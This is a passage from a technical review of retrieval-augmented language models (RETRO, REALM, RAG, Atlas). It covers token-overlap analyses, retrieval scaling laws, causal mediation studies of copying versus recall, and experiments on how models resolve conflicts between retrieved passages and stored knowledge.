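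The test doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the limit applies only to the longest shared run, while the score averages over the whole chunk. A 64-token chunk that shares three separate 7-token runs with a neighbour passes the strictest limit, although a third of its tokens match. Those 21 tokens could account for RETRO's entire advantage on that chunk.

### Sorting tokens by overlap

In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) looked at individual tokens. They rebuilt RETRO at about the size of its 425-million-parameter version, with 52 billion tokens of text, roughly 2.5% of the original collection. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on GitHub code and by 3% on Wikipedia.

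They then sorted every token of the validation text into buckets $\Phi(n)$, where $n$ is the length in tokens of the longest run of text ending with that token that appears verbatim in one of the neighbours retrieved for the preceding chunk. Tokens that appear in no neighbour go into $\Phi(0)$.

Suppose the neighbour is "when the Port Ellery light opened in 1874 crowds came", and the model has to predict "the tower opened in 1874 and still stands". Counting each word as a token, and assuming that the word before "the" doesn't match, the sorting goes like this:

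| Token | Longest match that ends with it | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| the | the | $\Phi(1)$ |
| tower | none | $\Phi(0)$ |
| opened | opened | $\Phi(1)$ |
| in | opened in | $\Phi(2)$ |
| 1874 | opened in 1874 | $\Phi(3)$ |
| and, still, stands | none | $\Phi(0)$ |

With retrieval on, the average loss in $\Phi(5)$ was only 6% of the loss in $\Phi(0)$. Some of that gap would exist without retrieval, because a token in the middle of a common phrase is easy to predict anyway. Norlund and colleagues therefore also measured how much retrieval reduced the loss on each token. Retrieval helped on balance in every bucket from $\Phi(1)$ up, and it almost never hurt from $\Phi(3)$ up. In $\Phi(0)$, it made some tokens easier to predict and others harder, and it hurt slightly on balance. They concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying tokens verbatim.

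That conclusion is also too strong, because a token's bucket depends on whether the token appears in the neighbour. One model might predict "1874" because it identifies the neighbour as describing the same lighthouse, and another because it continues the phrase "opened in". Both gains are counted in $\Phi(3)$. A retrieved date or name can hardly help unless it appears in the neighbour, so even a model that used its neighbours perfectly would make most of its factual gains on overlapping tokens.

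The sorting also puts successful copying in the higher buckets and failed copying in $\Phi(0)$. If the text had continued with "1891", that token would have gone into $\Phi(0)$, and a model that had raised the probability of "1874" would have done worse there.

A passage about a lighthouse could make words like "keeper" or "lantern" more probable even if it contained neither, but the result for $\Phi(0)$ shows that any such help was too small to outweigh the harm from misplaced copying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this model gained little from the general meaning of its neighbours, but weak evidence about how it used the facts in them.

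Model size and the choice of comparison model also limit the result. The largest RETRO has nearly 18 times as many parameters as the model tested, and Norlund and colleagues speculate that larger models improve mainly on tokens that don't overlap. Their comparison model was the same network with its cross-attention layers removed, so it had also trained with retrieval. If that training made the decoder worse at phrases it could usually copy, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of copying. A large distortion is unlikely, because in the original RETRO results the model with retrieval switched off matched an ordinary one on average. But that average covers all tokens and could hide a difference on the overlapping ones. Wang and colleagues trained separate ordinary models and confirmed the overall gain, but they didn't break it down by overlap.

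### Changing the neighbours

A stronger test is to change what the model retrieves. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, kept the weights of a 630-million-parameter RETRO fixed and replaced only its retriever. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with neighbours chosen by text embeddings, and 8.95 with neighbours chosen by BM25, which matches words. Across chunks, the gain from retrieval correlated more strongly with the number of shared tokens (rank correlation 0.49) than with embedding similarity (0.33). This model therefore predicted running text better with similarly worded neighbours than with neighbours that an embedding model rated as similar in meaning.

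Retrieved text is useful when it overlaps with the text that comes next, which the retriever can't search for. *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (2023) describes a model that retrieves earlier chunks of the same long document. A second language model scores candidate chunks by how much they raise the probability of the next chunk, and the retriever learns to reproduce that ranking. On a collection of books, perplexity was 13.91 with this retriever, 14.32 with one that learned from word overlap alone, and 14.60 for a RETRO-style model with BM25. The chunks BM25 found shared the most words with the query, but not with the text that followed. The model also improved, though usually by less, when its retriever missed the chunks the scoring model preferred.

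In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's layers to a GPT model with 345 million parameters. They trained ten versions, each with a different cap on how many tokens a retrieved neighbour could share with the chunk that triggered the search, and tested all ten with uncapped neighbours. Raising the cap made little difference up to about 32 shared tokens. Above that, perplexity dropped sharply. Every version eventually reached about the same perplexity, but versions with higher caps reached it sooner.

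The low-cap versions also did worse on Natural Questions, where the researchers supplied the relevant passages as neighbours. This suggests that copying overlapping text in training teaches a model to use its neighbours at all, including when it answers questions, and that a model trained only on loosely related neighbours learns to ignore them. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the low-cap versions may have trained with fewer neighbours as well as less similar ones. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann filled the gaps with zeros when too few neighbours met the cap.

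This learning sped up when a paraphrase of the query chunk, written by Llama 3 8B, replaced a randomly chosen one of the four retrieved chunks. Perplexity reached its minimum after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000.

### Drawing a conclusion from a retrieved document

None of these experiments shows whether a model can use a retrieved document to work out something the document doesn't state in the required form. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to test this in *Latent learning*. The term comes from psychology, where it means picking up information that isn't useful for the current task but may help in a later one.

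In one task, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether small transformers could reverse invented facts about 1,000 entities. For example, "Dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". They trained the models from scratch on 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals, then tested them on the 200 missing reversals. The ordinary model could recall the original facts behind these reversals and could reverse a fact placed in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the missing reversals when it had to rely on its weights alone.

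For the retrieval version, the experimenters placed at least one relevant training document in the context, mixed with irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. They left the retrieved tokens out of the loss. This model got most of the missing reversals right. The benefit disappeared when all the retrieved documents were irrelevant, so it didn't come from longer or more varied inputs. Training the ordinary model with much larger batches didn't help either.

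A second task used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. For some codebooks, certain input-output pairs appeared in the definition but never in a worked encoding. The ordinary model could recite these definitions and apply one that was in its prompt, but it failed to encode with the unused pairs from memory. The model succeeded when the right definition was retrieved.

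These results show why overlap alone can't identify copying. In "fep are meeker than dax", the last word also appears in the retrieved sentence "dax are fiercer than fep", so Norlund and colleagues would sort it into $\Phi(1)$ as an overlapping token. But a model has to reverse the relation to get "dax", because copying the word after "than" in the retrieved sentence would give "fep".

The experiments don't show that RETRO does this. The experimenters picked the relevant documents, so the model never had to find them, and the data were artificial. The model also had retrieval in both training and testing, so it's unclear how much the training contributed. Since the ordinary model could already reverse a fact in its prompt, giving it the right document at test time might have been enough.

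Another comparison suggests that retrieval during training isn't sufficient by itself. Some of the ordinary training documents contained both a fact and its reversal, so the model could practise using one part of a document to predict another. Without those documents, the retrieval model scored only about 12% on the missing reversals, and the equivalent change on the codebook task left it at about 6%. The model apparently learned most of its skill at using retrieved text from ordinary documents in which earlier text helped predict later text.

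The retrieved documents in these tasks came from the model's own training data, so they supplied no new information. They helped because the model could use a fact more effectively when it was in the context than when it was only in the weights.

### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh and colleagues measured how the benefit of retrieval depends on the model and the datastore. Their six models follow the open OLMo-2 design, have 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The datastores came from the same corpus, and the tests covered nine benchmarks. Because the models had no retrieval during pretraining, the results show what retrieval adds to models that haven't adapted to it.

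They summarized the results in a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from the amounts of each resource. The loss here measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer:

$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + L_0 - C\, N^{-\delta} \left(\frac{D/N}{10}\right)^{-\zeta} \log(1 + \eta R)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pretraining tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions. The other letters are constants that Singh and colleagues fitted separately for each benchmark.

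The first three terms give the loss without retrieval. The term $A N^{-\alpha}$ shrinks as the model grows, $B D^{-\beta}$ shrinks as it trains on more text, and $L_0$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The subtracted term is the gain from retrieval, and $C$ sets its overall size. If $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were both 0, a given datastore would help every model equally. A positive $\delta$ means that smaller models gain more, and a positive $\zeta$ means that models with fewer training tokens per parameter gain more.

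The exponents $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were both positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, $\delta$ was 0.604 and $\zeta$ was 0.258. With the same datastore and the same training per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters would gain about four times as much from retrieval as one with a billion ($10^{0.604} \approx 4.0$). A model trained on 10 tokens per parameter would gain about 1.8 times as much as a model of the same size trained on 100.

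Because of the logarithm, each further addition to the datastore helps less. The measurements follow the same pattern, with one datastore token per parameter already giving a median of 91% of the largest gain. For the smallest model, that is a random sample of 30 million tokens of web text. On every benchmark, the fitted $\eta$ reached the upper limit Singh and colleagues had set, so we can't tell from these data how small a datastore could be and still help.

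Such a small sample probably doesn't contain the answers to most of the test questions. Singh and colleagues inspected the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic of a factual question without stating the answer. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from related vocabulary, or from having any text before the question. A control with irrelevant passages, like the one in the latent-learning experiments, would show how much of the gain comes from these effects.

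The formula's predictions of loss were off by an average of 6.3% for combinations of model size and training length that it hadn't been fitted to. The error was 33% when the formula was extrapolated from larger models to the 30-million-parameter model.

Singh and colleagues also used their fits to estimate how many extra pretraining tokens would give the same improvement as one datastore token. On Natural Questions, the estimate was 0.23 for models trained on about 1 token per parameter, 2.7 at 10 tokens per parameter and 13.6 at 100. A barely trained model gains more from an extra pretraining token than from a datastore token, presumably because it still lacks the language skills to use a passage. A heavily trained model improves so slowly with more training that even a small gain from retrieval takes many pretraining tokens to match.

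Those figures count only tokens, but embedding a datastore also takes computation. Singh and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. For the 30-million-parameter model, embedding the largest datastore took about 12 times as much computation as the longest pretraining run, and for the 3-billion-parameter model it took about a quarter as much as the longest run.

### Why small models gain in likelihood and larger ones in accuracy

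The formula describes the probability of the correct answer, but on a multiple-choice test a model scores only if it ranks that answer first. Singh and colleagues refitted the formula to the error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and both exponents were negative on all six. By this measure, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. The likelihood result was the opposite on five of the six benchmarks.

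To find where the reversal came from, they used the *Brier loss*, a measure that lies between the two. It divides each choice's probability by the total for all the choices, so that the probabilities add up to 1, then sums the squared differences from a perfect answer. The Brier loss mostly agreed with the error rate, so the reversal appears as soon as the wrong answers enter the calculation.

An invented example with two choices shows how this can happen:

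| | Correct answer, without and with retrieval | Wrong answer, without and with retrieval | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.002 → 0.007 | 33% → 36% |
| Large model | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 48% → 61% |

Retrieval multiplies the small model's probability for the correct answer by 4 (a gain of 1.39 in log-probability) and the large model's by only 1.4 (a gain of 0.34). But the small model still assigns the wrong answer a higher probability, because the passage raised the probability of both answers almost equally. In the large model, the correct answer becomes the more probable one.

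This is probably because likelihood and accuracy measure different effects of a passage. A small model initially gives all the answers very low probabilities, so a passage on the right topic can greatly raise the probability of the correct one just by introducing relevant words. Those words often make the wrong choices more probable too, because test writers choose plausible ones. To prefer the correct choice, the model has to work out which choice the passage supports, and larger, better-trained models are better at that. If so, perplexity alone is a poor guide to which models benefit most from retrieval in practice.

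### Access benefit and novelty premium

In the main experiments, Singh and colleagues filled the datastore with documents that the model hadn't trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, they also built datastores from the model's own training data. The improvement from this reused text is the *access benefit*, because retrieval only gives the model renewed access to text it trained on. The further improvement from unseen text is the *novelty premium*. If perplexity on the correct answers were 5.0 without retrieval, 4.2 with reused text and 4.0 with unseen text, the access benefit would be 0.8, or 80% of the total gain, and the novelty premium would be 0.2.

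The measured share ranged from 72% to 92%. The novelty premium was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training per parameter increased. So most of what retrieval added in these tests was available from text the models had already trained on.

Fang, Voice and colleagues found much the same with larger models in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025). They pretrained five models, from 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and retrieved from the same datasets at test time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, retrieval raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.3% to 81.9%. By their estimate, the model would have needed 2.88 times as much pretraining computation to reach that score without retrieval. The average across the five models was 4.86 times.

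The datasets contained more text than the smaller models had trained on, so part of the gain could have come from new documents. Fang and colleagues checked this for the smallest model by rebuilding the exact text it had trained on and using only that as the datastore. The model's MMLU accuracy was 48.7% without retrieval, 58.6% with its own training text and 60.6% with the full datasets. The training text alone accounts for about 83% of the gain, which is within the range that Singh and colleagues found with a different measure and smaller models.

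Leaked test questions don't explain the gain on MMLU either. About 14% of the questions appeared in the datasets, but removing every retrieved document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with a question barely changed the result. The datasets also contained 32% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, and removing the overlapping documents reduced the gain there, although a clear improvement remained.

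Part of the benefit of renewed access comes from facts that the model's weights didn't retain. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.5% without retrieval and 74.0% with it on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Meta hasn't published the model's training data, but that data probably overlaps heavily with the retrieval datastore, and Wikipedia contains the answers to more than 70% of the questions.

Better recall can't fully explain the gains from retrieval, because on MMLU they were larger in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical knowledge may be harder to absorb in pretraining, and that the longer context may also allow the model to do extra processing. The latent-learning experiments also suggest that more than recall is involved, since their models could recite a codebook but still needed it in context to use all of it.

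Retrieval changed 28% of the 6.4-billion-parameter model's MMLU answers, while switching to a model about twice as large changed 40%. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that models ignore unhelpful passages more often than they are misled by them. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignored an unhelpful passage, because the passage may have supported the answer the model would have given anyway.

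The gain in accuracy shrank steadily with model size in these experiments, from 11.9 percentage points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. Singh and colleagues had found larger gains for larger models, but their largest model was smaller than the smallest one here. The two results are consistent if very small models can't use the passages well and very large ones already know more of the answers. But the benchmarks and retrievers differed, and no single experiment has shown the gain rising and then falling as models get larger.

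New information can be valuable even though the novelty premium is small. Singh and colleagues took their unseen documents from the same web corpus as the training data, and web pages repeat one another, so a document can be new to the model without containing a new fact. For example, one of their models answered "200 years ago" when asked when anyone was last on the Moon, and changed this to 1972 after retrieving text about the Apollo missions. Many other pages give that date. An up-to-date datastore matters much more for facts that change, as the 2020 test with office-holders showed.

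Retrieving text that the model was trained on also makes it harder to trace an answer to its source. If the model trained on the sentence about 1874 and then retrieves it, the date is in the passage and perhaps also in the weights. Only a knowledge conflict can show which one the model relied on.

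## Atlas: joint training of retriever and reader, and tests with conflicting passages

REALM, RAG and Atlas train the retriever along with the language model, which RETRO does not. Their only feedback is the text that the system should produce. Researchers call the language model the *reader*, because it reads the passages and produces the answer. Atlas, which Meta released in 2022, was the strongest of the three. A later study intervened on its internal vectors to find out when it copies from a passage and when it answers from its weights.

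### How an answer trains the retriever

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to restore words hidden in ordinary sentences using retrieved passages, without labels showing which passage is right. It uses the same weighted sum that RAG later used in fine-tuning. The probability of the correct output, $p(y \mid x)$, is the sum over candidate passages $z$ of the retriever's probability $p(z \mid x)$ times the reader's probability $p(y \mid x, z)$.

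Suppose a user asks when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened, and the retriever returns two passages. Passage A gives the date, and passage B is about the lighthouse at Cape Morrow.

| Passage | Retriever's probability | Reader's probability of "1874" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.42, which gives a loss of 0.87. If the retriever gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the sum would be 0.74 and the loss only 0.30. Training therefore pushes the retriever towards A. Guu and colleagues worked out how hard it pushes each passage's score:

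$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

For A this is (0.9/0.42 − 1) × 0.4, or about +0.46, and for B it is −0.46. A passage gains when the reader does better with it than with the candidates on average.

The retriever learns very little from facts already stored in the reader's weights. If the weights hold the date, the reader may give "1874" a probability of 0.9 with either passage, so $r(z)$ is zero for both and the retriever learns nothing. The same happens if the reader ignores its passages and does equally badly with each.

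An untrained retriever returns unrelated passages, so the reader learns to ignore them and the retriever gets no useful training signal. Guu and colleagues designed REALM to reduce this problem. They first trained the retriever to match a sentence to the document it came from. They also hid names and dates instead of random words, because a reader can often guess a random word from its neighbours. This choice raised accuracy on their Natural Questions development set from 32.3% to 38.2%. Finally, they added an empty passage to the candidates, which training can credit when the reader doesn't need retrieved text.

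REALM re-embedded its 13 million passages about every 500 training steps to keep up with the changing retriever. When the team did this 30 times less often, accuracy fell to 28.7%.

The REALM paper gives an example sentence about drawing an equilateral triangle, with the word "Fermat" missing from "3 is a Fermat prime". BERT, which has no retrieval, gave the missing word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. REALM gave it 1.0 when reading a passage about another Fermat prime, but only 0.129 when summing over all eight candidate passages, weighted by the retriever's probabilities. The retriever can therefore have given that passage a probability of at most 0.129, so the remaining error came from the retriever rather than the reader.

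In RAG, Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that sums over the passages again at every token:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

This lets different passages supply different words, and we can calculate each passage's share of the credit for a word. When the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had most of the credit at the start of that title, but the credit spread out over the passages after the title's first token. Lewis and colleagues then gave the generator the words "The Sun" without any retrieval, and it completed the title from its weights. The passage had apparently selected the title, and the weights could supply the rest of it.

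These shares are still poor citations because the sum has no term for the model's weights. It divides all the credit among the passages even when the answer came from the weights, which does happen. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

### How Atlas trains both parts

*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses a T5 model with up to 11 billion parameters as the reader. It reads 20 passages together, as in Fusion-in-Decoder. This helps it combine evidence, but there is no longer a sum with one term per passage, so the retriever needs another source of feedback.

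The team's solution is *Perplexity Distillation*. The reader scores the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ with each passage $d_k$ alone, and the scores become a target for the retriever:

$$p_k = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid d_k, q)}{\sum_{i} p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid d_i, q)}$$

In the lighthouse example, the targets are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and training moves the retriever's probabilities towards them from 0.4 and 0.6. REALM's objective would keep pushing A's probability towards 1.

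Izacard and colleagues compared four ways to train the retriever, including Perplexity Distillation. Another method removes each passage in turn and measures how much the answer's probability drops. It therefore trains the retriever with the same removal test that is used to measure a model's reliance on a passage. None of the four was consistently better than the others, and the team chose Perplexity Distillation because it was stable and needed little compute.

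They also tested which part of the training mattered. These are scores on Natural Questions for a 3-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on only 64 examples:

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 6.5% |
| Retrieval in fine-tuning only | 9.0% |
| Pretraining with retrieval, retriever frozen | 39.9% |
| Pretraining with retrieval, both parts trained | 45.0% |

Adding passages only during fine-tuning hardly helped, because 64 examples are too few to teach a reader to use 20 passages. Pretraining with retrieval added about 31 points even with a frozen retriever, so most of the gain came from training the reader. With 1,024 examples, training the retriever during pretraining made little difference (44.9% against 45.3%). Training it mattered more during fine-tuning, where freezing it cut the 64-example score from 45.0% to 36.8%.

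Pretraining the retriever helped more in REALM's experiments than in Atlas's, probably because Atlas began with a much better retriever, which left less to improve. REALM's system scored 31.3% without REALM's pretraining, 37.4% with only the pretrained retriever, and 35.3% with only the pretrained reader.

The 11-billion-parameter Atlas did well for its size:

| Test | Comparison | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
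| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 39.6% (PaLM, 540 billion parameters) | 42.4% |
| Natural Questions, all training data | 34.5% (T5, closed-book) | 60.4% |
| MMLU, 5 examples per subject | 36.1% (T5, closed-book) | 43.4% |
| MMLU, 95,000 extra examples | 54.0% (T5, closed-book) | 65.8% |

The comparison with PaLM isn't quite fair, since PaLM only had the examples in its prompt, while Atlas was trained on them. When trained on all the data, Atlas also scored well above Fusion-in-Decoder's earlier 51.4% and RETRO's 45.5%. Using a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, close to when people asked the questions, raised Atlas's score further, to 64.0%.

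Singh and colleagues also name REALM and Atlas as signs that retrieval can move knowledge out of the weights, but the Atlas results don't test this. The closed-book scores come from separately trained T5 models, not from Atlas with its passages removed. Atlas also started from a T5 model that had already been through ordinary pretraining, which took far more computation than the 10,000 steps with retrieval. Nothing in those later steps rewards the model for forgetting any facts T5 had already stored.

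What Izacard and colleagues did test is whether Atlas's answers follow its datastore. They chose questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer plays for, and fine-tuned Atlas on 248 of them with the 2017 answers. Then they swapped the datastore:

| Datastore | Gives the 2017 answer | Gives the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
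| Wikipedia from 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |

Atlas's answers changed with the datastore even though it had been fine-tuned on the old answers. But a closed-book T5 with the same fine-tuning gave only 12.1% of the 2017 answers correctly, so for most of these questions the weights probably held no answer that could conflict with the passage. A proper test of conflict needs questions that the model can answer correctly without retrieval.

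The retrieved passages aren't a reliable record of where an answer came from either. The Atlas team read the passages retrieved for 50 correct MMLU answers. In 28% of cases a passage answered the question outright (including 2% that contained the exam question itself), in 44% the passages gave useful background, and in the remaining 28% the team found nothing that obviously helped.

### When Atlas copies and when it recalls

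Farahani and Johansson (2024) ran such a test in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*. They used a version of Atlas fine-tuned on Natural Questions and kept only questions that it answered correctly both with and without a passage. More than 1,200 questions passed this filter, so Atlas still had facts in its weights after training with retrieval. They then wrote one-sentence passages from templates, such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm", and replaced the answer with another of the same type.

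Their examples for "What is the capital of Sweden?" show how small changes in wording can switch the source of the answer:

| What the passage says | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
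| Milan became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Atlas copied "Milan" when the passage mentioned Sweden and answered from its weights when the passage didn't. It copied "Milan" even from the third passage, which doesn't say that Milan is the capital of anything. Atlas relied on that passage even though it doesn't support the answer, so citing it would be incorrect.

To find which parts of the network carried the effect, Farahani and Johansson used *causal mediation analysis*, a method for measuring how much of an effect passes through one component. Their outcome measure compares the false answer with the true one:

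$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{passage})}$$

For example, with the original passage, the model might give "Milan" a probability of 0.01 and "Stockholm" 0.90, which makes $Y$ about −4.5. With the altered passage, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.05, which makes $Y$ about 2.8. The total effect of altering the passage is the difference, 7.3.

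The next run uses the original passage again, but replaces one internal vector with its counterpart from the altered run. If the two answers become equally likely, $Y$ rises from −4.5 to 0. The *indirect effect* of that vector is then 4.5, or 62% of the total. Repeating this for each position and layer shows which vectors carry the copied answer.

The vectors at the position of the answer ("Milan") carried almost all of the effect. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (called an MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The MLPs in the middle layers mattered more than attention did, and blocking them made the model much worse at copying. Farahani and Johansson think these MLPs convert the name into a form that T5's decoder can output, but the experiment shows only where the effect passes through the model.

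In a second experiment, the researchers examined why the model copies at all, using only passages that contained the false answer. They added noise to the embeddings of either the subject ("Sweden") or the words for the relation ("capital"), then restored individual vectors. The subject and the relation had almost equally large effects on whether the model followed the passage. The effect ran through these words in the early layers and moved to the answer in the later layers, where attention played a larger part. This is consistent with the model first judging whether the passage is relevant and then extracting the answer.

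Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas relies more on the passage than on its weights when it could use either. However, they report effect sizes but not the overall share of questions on which Atlas gave the false answer. They also gave Atlas one short, clear passage instead of the usual 20. The pattern was similar with real retrieved passages, but only after they filtered out any passage that mentioned the subject or the answer more than once.

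### How training data sets the balance

Atlas was trained with passages of varying quality, and Farahani and Johansson point out that it had to learn to rely on the knowledge in its weights when the passages were poor. Experiments on other reader models show how much the training passages matter.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 readers with one retrieved passage per question. If that passage doesn't contain the answer, the reader can lower its loss only by memorizing the answer. They varied the quality of the training passages and found that readers trained on worse passages more often gave a memorized answer when a later passage contradicted it. Readers trained only on passages that contained the answer hardly ever did.

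Most of the memorized answers came from fine-tuning. The memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% on the others. In the first group, the ratio rose with the size of the reader, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, about a quarter as many as there were original examples, with the altered answer as the correct one. The reader could no longer do well by memorizing:

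| Questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Accuracy on unaltered passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Test questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Test questions, answers not seen | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| News questions from another dataset | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

Accuracy fell only on the training questions, where memorizing had helped, and rose most on test questions with new answers. The new training had made the model better at reading passages, as well as more likely to answer from a passage that was false.

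The number of training passages has a similar effect. The readers in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* trained with 50 to 100 passages per question and gave memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time. The proposed reason is again retrieval quality. With that many passages, at least one is much more likely to contain the answer, so the reader learns to rely on them. These readers' confidence barely changed when the sources contradicted each other. Longpre and colleagues' single-passage reader, however, was less confident after the alteration in 74% of cases from its training set, so lower confidence indicates conflict in only some systems.

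*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for fine-tuning models on specialist document collections. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions that came with several irrelevant documents. They included the document with the answer in a chosen share of the examples and deliberately left it out of the rest. The training answers included reasoning with quotations from the documents. The aim was to teach the model to pick out the right document when it is there, and to memorize the subject matter for when it isn't.

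On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, RAFT scored 35.3%, against 4.4% for a model fine-tuned without documents and then given them at test time. On questions about Hugging Face's programming interfaces, RAFT scored 74.0%, against 42.6%. These gains come from the whole recipe, including the quotations and the irrelevant documents. When the team varied only the share of training examples that included the right document, the best share ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the dataset, so withholding it didn't always help. RAFT's scores measure accuracy with truthful documents. The results of Longpre and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way would keep its memorized answer more often when a document contradicts it.

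A model's reliance on the passages it is given can also shift during a single training run. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested models during instruction tuning with passages that contradicted what the models had already learned. The models first followed the passages more often, as expected, and then less and less, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. This happened with Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and several instruction datasets.

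Goyal and colleagues propose that the decline comes from training examples in which the passage repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, the largest losses come from examples with unfamiliar facts, which the model can get right only by using the passage. Once it has learned to do that, those losses are small, and the familiar examples account for a growing share of each update. On these examples, the model can predict the answer as well from its weights as from the passage, so it can lower its loss by relying on its weights. When the researchers trained only on examples that required the passage, the decline went away. Adding altered passages to the training data helped with similar conflicts but much less with other kinds.

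This mechanism resembles REALM's problem with memorized facts. When a passage repeats what the model has already stored in its parameters, training provides no signal for the retriever to find it or for the reader to use it. Mixing retrieved text into training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it, and the training has to include cases in which the model needs the passage.

### The task decides which source should win

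Most conflict experiments count it as a failure when a model keeps its memorized answer, but the better answer depends on what the user asked for. If a passage says that Milan is the capital of Sweden, a user who wants to know the capital is better served by "Stockholm", even though a summary of the passage should say "Milan". Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied this difference experimentally in *Task Matters*.

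For each model, the researchers collected answers that it gave consistently across reworded prompts. They paired each question with three passages: one that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it implausibly. They then used the same material in tasks with different instructions. When the models only had to copy out a sentence, the conflict hardly affected their performance. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all of them did worse if it contradicted their original answer, and GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

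The opposite failure, using a passage despite instructions to ignore it, was larger. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed, 33.7% when it was a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% when it was an implausible one. The plausible contradictions came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so many of them may have been right, and the low score doesn't mean that the model believed falsehoods two thirds of the time. It does show that an instruction to ignore a passage often fails.

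*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, from May 2026, found that instructions worked better when the false answers were drawn at random. Five models received the same 100 questions, each with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, all five gave its answer every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer in 6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. A measured rate of reliance therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

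The false sentence also had less effect when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed it 84% of the time, and 71% of the time for well-known subjects, compared with 98% when the sentence came directly before the question. An experiment that shows the passage first may therefore fail to detect knowledge that would have led the model to reject the passage if it had answered first.

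*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a passage contradicts parametric memory, long-context models become steadily more likely to answer from memory as the input grows. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low memorization in readers trained on 50 to 100 passages, because those readers had learned to search many passages for an answer.

Fine-tuning can still push a model strongly towards the passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that a model's internal vectors differ measurably between statements that agree with its weights and statements that contradict them. A small classifier can use this difference to mark the contradicting statements. The paper then fine-tunes the model with an extra loss that rewards attention to the marked text:

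$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

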